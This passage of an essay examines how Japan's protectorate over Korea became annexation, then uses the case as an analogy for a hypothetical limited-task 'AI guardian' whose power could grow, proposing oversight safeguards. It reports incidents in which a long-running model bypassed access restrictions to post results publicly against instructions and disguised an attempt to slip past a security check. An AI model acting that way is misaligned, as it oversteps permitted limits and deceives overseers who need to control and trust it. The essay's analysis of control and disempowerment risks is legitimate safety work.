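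His policies offer some support. He wanted Korea to have its own legal codes and judges, which Japan would hardly have needed if it expected to impose its own law within a few years. Annexation would also have made Japan responsible for the whole cost of governing Korea.

However, in April 1907, during the talks with Russia, Itō advised the foreign minister to make clear that the "further development" of Japan's relations with Korea could include annexation. He was therefore keeping the option open three months before he publicly denied any need for it. He may have wanted only to make sure that Russia could never object, but he would have had no reason to raise the matter if he had ruled out annexation.

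In a set of undated notes, Itō sketched a Korean parliament with a lower house of ten members from each of the eight old provinces and an upper house of fifty aristocrats. Korean ministers would form the cabinet, under a viceroy. Since a viceroy governs on behalf of another ruler, this scheme suits a Korea that already belongs to Japan. Itō could have supported both Korean autonomy and annexation, if he imagined an annexed Korea that managed many of its own affairs.

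Historians have drawn different conclusions from this record, and Kubo reviews several of them. Unno Fukuju regards Itō as a colonialist, but distinguishes him from Japan's later military leaders because Itō wanted to work with the other powers. Takii Kazuhiro describes him as a gradual reformer who believed in spreading modern institutions and failed to understand Korean nationalism. Ogawara Hiroyuki rejects the contrast between a mild Itō and the harsh regime that followed. He argues that Itō saw the system of 1907 as a transition to annexation, with Korea becoming a self-governing colony. In Ogawara's account, Itō tried to win consent for annexation through legal reforms and his use of the Korean emperor, but Korean society rejected them.

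Ogawara's interpretation fits the evidence best, because it explains the telegram of 1907 and Itō's easy agreement in 1909 without treating his reforms as a sham. It is less secure about timing, because if the notes date from 1909, Itō might have designed the self-governing colony only after he had given up on the protectorate. Moriyama Shigenori's view that Itō and other leaders saw annexation as *kyūkyoku no mokuhyō* avoids this difficulty. Lone translates the phrase as "an extreme goal", but it more usually means an ultimate one. On that reading, annexation was a distant aim for which Itō was prepared to wait, perhaps indefinitely.

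Kubo is impatient with attempts to defend Itō. She writes that he imposed the protectorate, created the institutions that made annexation go smoothly, and then readily agreed to step down when others in Tokyo wanted him to. The historian Mark Peattie, whom Samurai Archives quotes, similarly credits Itō with "well-intentioned reforms" that went together with "systematically liquidating Korean political institutions". Both judgments are about what Itō did, so they would hold even if he had sincerely hoped to avoid annexation. He relied on his own restraint to limit powers that his successors would inherit.

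### The army and the cabinet

Some Japanese leaders were more open to annexation than Itō was. When ministers and elder statesmen met on 10 July 1907 to discuss the Hague mission, one option was for Gojong to give up his throne to the Japanese emperor, which would have amounted to annexation. Yamagata and Terauchi, both soldiers, answered that this should not happen "today". Most of the others opposed it. The two soldiers' answer is the clearest sign before 1909 of an aim to annex Korea eventually, with no set date, but the others' opposition shows that Japan's leaders as a group did not yet share that aim.

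The army had practical reasons to want more direct control, since its officers in Korea thought that civilians were too lenient and that Korean officials could not be trusted. Akashi's plan to place gendarmes in every village went well beyond suppressing the revolt. None of this required annexation, because an army can control the countryside without a change in sovereignty. But officers who considered Korean ministers an obstacle were unlikely to defend the Korean state when Katsura and Komura proposed to abolish it.

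Katsura and Komura turned this inclination into a policy. Between the spring of 1909 and the summer of 1910 they obtained Itō's agreement, had the cabinet adopt their draft, replaced Sone, took over the police and prepared the treaty. If planning means choosing a goal and arranging the steps to reach it, Japan was planning annexation by July 1909.

Even then the leaders disagreed about the pace. Hara Takashi, the former interior minister, thought gradual assimilation far safer, and wrote in his diary in May 1910 that "Katsura's haste stems entirely from his wish for glory for himself". Hara was not impartial, since he was a leading figure in the party of Saionji, Katsura's predecessor and rival, and had supported a firmer Korean policy during the war with Russia. But his remark suggests that the date could have depended on a politician's ambition as well as on conditions in Korea.

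### Diplomacy and the delay after 1905

Japan did not annex Korea until 1910, although in November 1905 it had an army in Seoul, Russia had lost the war, and the powers were closing their legations. This delay needs explaining if Japan had been planning annexation since 1904, and *Politics of Annexation* raises it against historians who treat every Japanese action since 1876 as a step towards annexation. It argues that Japan's leaders, including Itō and Komura, were concerned chiefly with foreign relations and disagreed about annexation until the last stage.

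The delay does not prove that Japan had no plan to annex Korea in 1905. The powers had accepted a protectorate that year, and Japan had publicly guaranteed Korea's independence only the year before. Japanese leaders who planned annexation could sensibly have waited until these commitments mattered less. Diplomacy explains the timing in 1910 well. Japan and Russia signed their agreement on Manchuria on 4 July, and Terauchi arrived in Seoul less than three weeks later.

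Britain learned little about the schedule. According to Komatsu, the British ambassador complained that Komura had told him, around the time of Terauchi's appointment, that annexation was too great a matter to happen within a year or two, and that he had reported this to London. Komatsu replied in Komura's defence that the timing depended on the Koreans and that the speed had surprised even the Residency-General. This is hard to believe of Komura, whose government had discussed on 3 June how to rule Korea after annexation. He more likely wanted to avoid foreign discussion until Japan could announce a signed treaty.

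Foreign acceptance made annexation safer but does not explain why Japan wanted to annex Korea. Japan had already controlled Korea's diplomacy for almost five years, so it could have left Sunjong on his throne if it had cared only about keeping other powers out.

### Whether the outcome needed a plan

Japanese officials could have taken over most of Korea's government by responding to each difficulty as it arose, without anyone planning to annex the country. The agreements contained open-ended duties and gave no outside party the power to settle disputes over their meaning, and Japan had troops in Korea to support its own interpretation. Whenever a Korean official obstructed a measure, Japan could remove his power more easily than it could persuade him. Each takeover then created a practical need for another, as control of tax collection had for control of policing.

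The Japanese cabinet had wanted to supervise Korean administration from the start, but control did not have to end in annexation, which required a deliberate decision. Britain had ruled Egypt for decades through a local monarch and his ministers. By 1909 Japan's position in Korea was stronger than Britain's in Egypt, and Japan could probably have kept Sunjong as a powerless emperor for many years.

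Annexation offered Japan several advantages that the protectorate could not. It ended Korea's treaties and the foreign consular courts that depended on them. It removed the throne, around which Koreans could rally and from which another emperor might send envoys abroad, as Gojong had. It also ended the promise that Japan would one day withdraw. These advantages were attractive partly because Japan was already paying for much of Korea's administration and had few Korean partners left to lose.

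Shortly before the treaty became public, Komatsu told a Korean who worked in his house that the man would soon be Japanese and must leave if he disliked the idea. The man replied that he was grateful, and that he had thought Korea already belonged to Japan. He was nearly right about who governed the country, but until 29 August there was still a Korean state that could legally claim its powers back.

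## Korea as a model for an AI guardian with a limited task

Japan took responsibility for one function of Korea's government and within five years controlled all of them. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that people will similarly give AI systems limited jobs and gradually lose control of much else. An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system that people give one protective task while they continue to govern themselves in everything else. For example, a country might have an AI system defend its computer networks but leave taxes, schools and courts to its politicians and officials.

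*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), a work of political theory, analyses an extreme version of this arrangement. In Rost's "bounded superintelligent authority", an AI system far more capable than any human institution has authority over one specified domain. Human governments keep all the powers they have not delegated, can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must periodically renew it. Rost asks only whether these limits would hold, and does not propose building such a system. An AI guardian could be much less capable, and might outperform people only at its own task.

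### Comparisons with conquest and colonial rule

Writers on AI have often drawn on colonial history. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three European conquerors as examples, but warned that one set of historical cases "doesn't prove anything about AI". Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, focuses more on unequal access to data. Conquerors are a poor match for a guardian because the people they conquered had not given them a task.

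Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long catalogue of historical analogies, includes some closer ones. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to collect taxes, keep an army and impose laws in much of India. In 1644 a Chinese general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat a rebellion, and they stayed to found a new dynasty. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and some of its history needs correcting. It describes the US Department of Homeland Security as a counterterrorism agency that quickly accumulated power over immigration and disaster response, but Congress created the department with those functions.

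No published work seems to compare AI with Japan's protectorate over Korea, so critics have not tested the analogy. The comparison is useful mainly because Japan's powers rested on written agreements, which let readers compare what Korea granted with what Japan took.

### The argument from Korea

The argument that an AI guardian's power would grow as Japan's did needs five premises:

1. The guardian's task depends on other functions of government.
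2. The guardian decides when the task is finished.
3. The people it protects cannot appeal to anyone else.
4. The guardian treats resistance as a reason for more control.
5. Each function it gains makes the next one easier to take.

All of these were true of Japan in Korea by the end of 1907. If they were also true of an AI guardian, its power would probably grow well beyond its task, even if nobody planned it. But some are more plausible for AI than others, and the people who set up a guardian could make some of them false.

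### The limits and end of the task

Almost any protective task depends on other functions. The network guardian would need to know what software hospitals use. It could protect hospitals better if it could also ban unsafe software, but replacing that software would cost money and so affect the health budget. Rost argues that complex problems rarely divide neatly between authorities, and that a system that can detect the connections has an incentive to expand in the name of coordination. Japanese officials in Korea found such a connection when their tax collectors needed police escorts.

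However, the guardian does not have to control everything its task depends on. It could report the unsafe software and leave the decision to the hospital. The networks would sometimes be less safe as a result, and people would have to accept that in order to decide for themselves.

The open-ended terms of the 1905 treaty, which did not specify who would judge when Korea was strong enough, should also be easy to avoid. Rost's authority needs regular renewal, and Rost cites the older precedent of the Roman dictator, an official with emergency powers who could serve for no more than six months. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* proposes the relationship of parent and child, in which humanity would gain more control over its own affairs as it matured. But a parent cannot postpone the age at which the law makes a child an adult, while a guardian that judged its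 own wards' maturity could prolong its authority, as Japan could.

Even with a fixed end date, people need reliable information to decide whether to renew the guardian's authority. Rost points out that a system much more capable than its overseers could influence the measures they use to judge it. The overseers might also depend on it too much to let it go. Miller gives a small example. When OpenAI tried to withdraw its GPT-4o model, users who had built their work around it protested until the company kept it available. A country would probably find it much harder to switch off the system that defended its banks and power stations.

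### Appeals and resistance

Korea's appeals failed because Japan controlled its diplomacy and the other powers had already accepted this. If a working state had an AI guardian, people could still appeal to the courts, the legislature or the company that built it. But the company might not judge their complaints neutrally. If it ran the guardian for profit, it could use the guardian to widen its own role, and the company would then resemble Japan more closely than the AI system would.

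The premise about appeals is more plausible for a system too powerful for anyone to punish. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would cooperate if humanity could credibly punish it. If humanity could not, the superintelligence might still have to compete with rivals for what people produce, or might take less so that people would go on producing. Korea is a reason for caution about relying on rivals, because rivalry between its neighbours protected it only until Japan defeated Russia and bargained with the other powers. Rival AI systems, or the companies that owned them, might also agree to leave each other alone.

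There is much less evidence that an AI guardian would respond to resistance by seeking more control. The closest examples come from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on a model that could work alone for very long periods. In an internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the task's public instructions, got around restrictions on outside access and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, a security check blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised the attempt to get past the check.

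These incidents show that an AI system can treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task. They don't show it seeking authority over the people who imposed the restriction, which the premise requires. But the people in charge of a guardian could make the premise true themselves. If protesters sabotaged the network guardian, a frightened government might let it monitor their messages, much as Japan responded to the Korean revolt by adding police.

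### How one transfer could lead to another

The last premise has more support from AI researchers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the systems that run society through many small steps. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI hostile to people.

Rost offers one explanation of how this could happen. Human institutions usually face several independent checks. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, these checks could fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work.

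Korea lost control even though many Koreans understood what Japan was doing, because each transfer left them with fewer means of refusing the next. Japan took the telegraph service before it demanded control of diplomacy, and it disbanded the army before it took the courts. People could likewise lose control of an AI guardian whose decisions they fully understood if they no longer had the staff or equipment to do without it.

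*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because a pause would give people time to notice a problem and take functions back. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it paused access to its long-running model, built a monitor that could stop the model's work, and tested the new safeguards on situations in which the model had misbehaved. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, though it was judging its own product. OpenAI was able to pause partly because few people were using the model. A pause would be more disruptive for a country that relied on an AI guardian every day.

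### Exceeding a task and receiving a larger one

An AI guardian could gain power either by exceeding its task or because people give it more to do. OpenAI's model exceeded its instructions. Rost describes how legislators, impressed by a system's results, might lawfully delegate more and more to it. Rost also describes a mix of the two, where the system acts beyond its authority in a crisis and people approve afterwards because the action worked.

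Monitoring and restricted access can stop a system that breaks its instructions, but not a legislature that votes to change them. To guard against such a vote, Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to alter, and for crises, rules that people agree on beforehand.

Korea is imperfect evidence for either route. Japan exceeded its mandate through its own regulations in December 1905, but Korean ministers, under pressure, signed most of the later transfers. Korea therefore offers little evidence about people who freely choose to give a successful guardian more work.

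Some people would not object to that choice. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity's relative share of wealth and decision-making authority shrinks but people and AI systems coexist without violence. The Korean case illustrates the risk of giving up power in return for promises, since Japan had guaranteed Korea's independence in 1904 and Koreans had no way to enforce the guarantee. It does not refute the idea of peaceful disempowerment, because Japan's takeover was violent.

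### How Japan differed from an AI guardian

Japan had its own interests in Korea, and troops in Seoul, before it obtained the first agreement of 1904. Korea is therefore evidence of what an armed state with its own interests can do with a limited mandate, but much weaker evidence that limited mandates grow by themselves. An AI guardian might have no interests that conflict with those of the people it protects, and it would start with only the access they gave it. Rost assumes a system that at least tries to carry out its mandate and still expects the mandate to expand. That conclusion rests on Rost's theory, and the Korean case offers little support for it.

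People also build and train AI systems, whereas Koreans had no part in shaping the Japanese state. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about the popular argument that humans should fear more intelligent machines because chimpanzees are now at the mercy of humans. He calls it "far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers can test a guardian before anyone depends on it, retrain it and limit its access. This is probably the most important difference, though it does not guarantee safety, since OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the behaviour that later made it pause its model.

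Another difference makes an AI guardian more worrying. Japan's shortage of officials and policemen left Koreans in the countryside some freedom. A developer could run many copies of an AI system at once, so an AI guardian might not face this shortage.

Korea is a single case, chosen because it ended in annexation, so it also cannot show how likely any of this is. Some other protectorates, such as the Ionian Islands, were not annexed by their protectors. Even a complete count of protectorates would not give a probability for AI guardians, because all the protectors were human governments.

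### Safeguards

The comparison is more useful for finding weak points in an arrangement than for predicting what an AI system will do. Each safeguard below is meant to prevent a specific failure that occurred in Korea.

| Safeguard | Failure in Korea | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A list of powers the guardian may not use, and an independent body to settle disputes | Japan interpreted its own powers | The body must understand the guardian's work |
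| A fixed end date, with renewal only by the people under protection | Japan could decide whether Korea was strong enough | People need information from other sources |
| Communications that the guardian does not run | Japan controlled the post and telegraph | This is hard if the task is to protect communications |
| Trained people and equipment ready to take the task back | Korea lost its army, courts and police | Keeping a reserve costs money |
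| Emergency powers that expire automatically | The Kempeitai stayed after the revolt had faded | A government may keep renewing them |

The independent body's decisions would have to be binding. In 2012, according to Rost, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed European Union law went beyond what the Union needed to do. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but it did not accept their objection and could have gone ahead under the rules. An AI guardian's overseers would need both the authority and the practical means to stop it.

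Overseers should also consider the combined effect of the guardian's actions. OpenAI found that a model's steps could each seem acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved, so it began to monitor whole sequences as well as single steps. Overseers could likewise review all the guardian's powers together whenever it asked for a new one. A Korean minister who considered only the police memorandum of 1910 would have missed how little the government could still do without Japan.

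The comparison cannot show that these safeguards would work, because nobody tried them in Korea. It also does not help with the technical problem of building a system that accepts correction even when it could resist. If that problem remains unsolved, a highly capable guardian might ignore an end date or a court ruling, as Japan ignored its promises.
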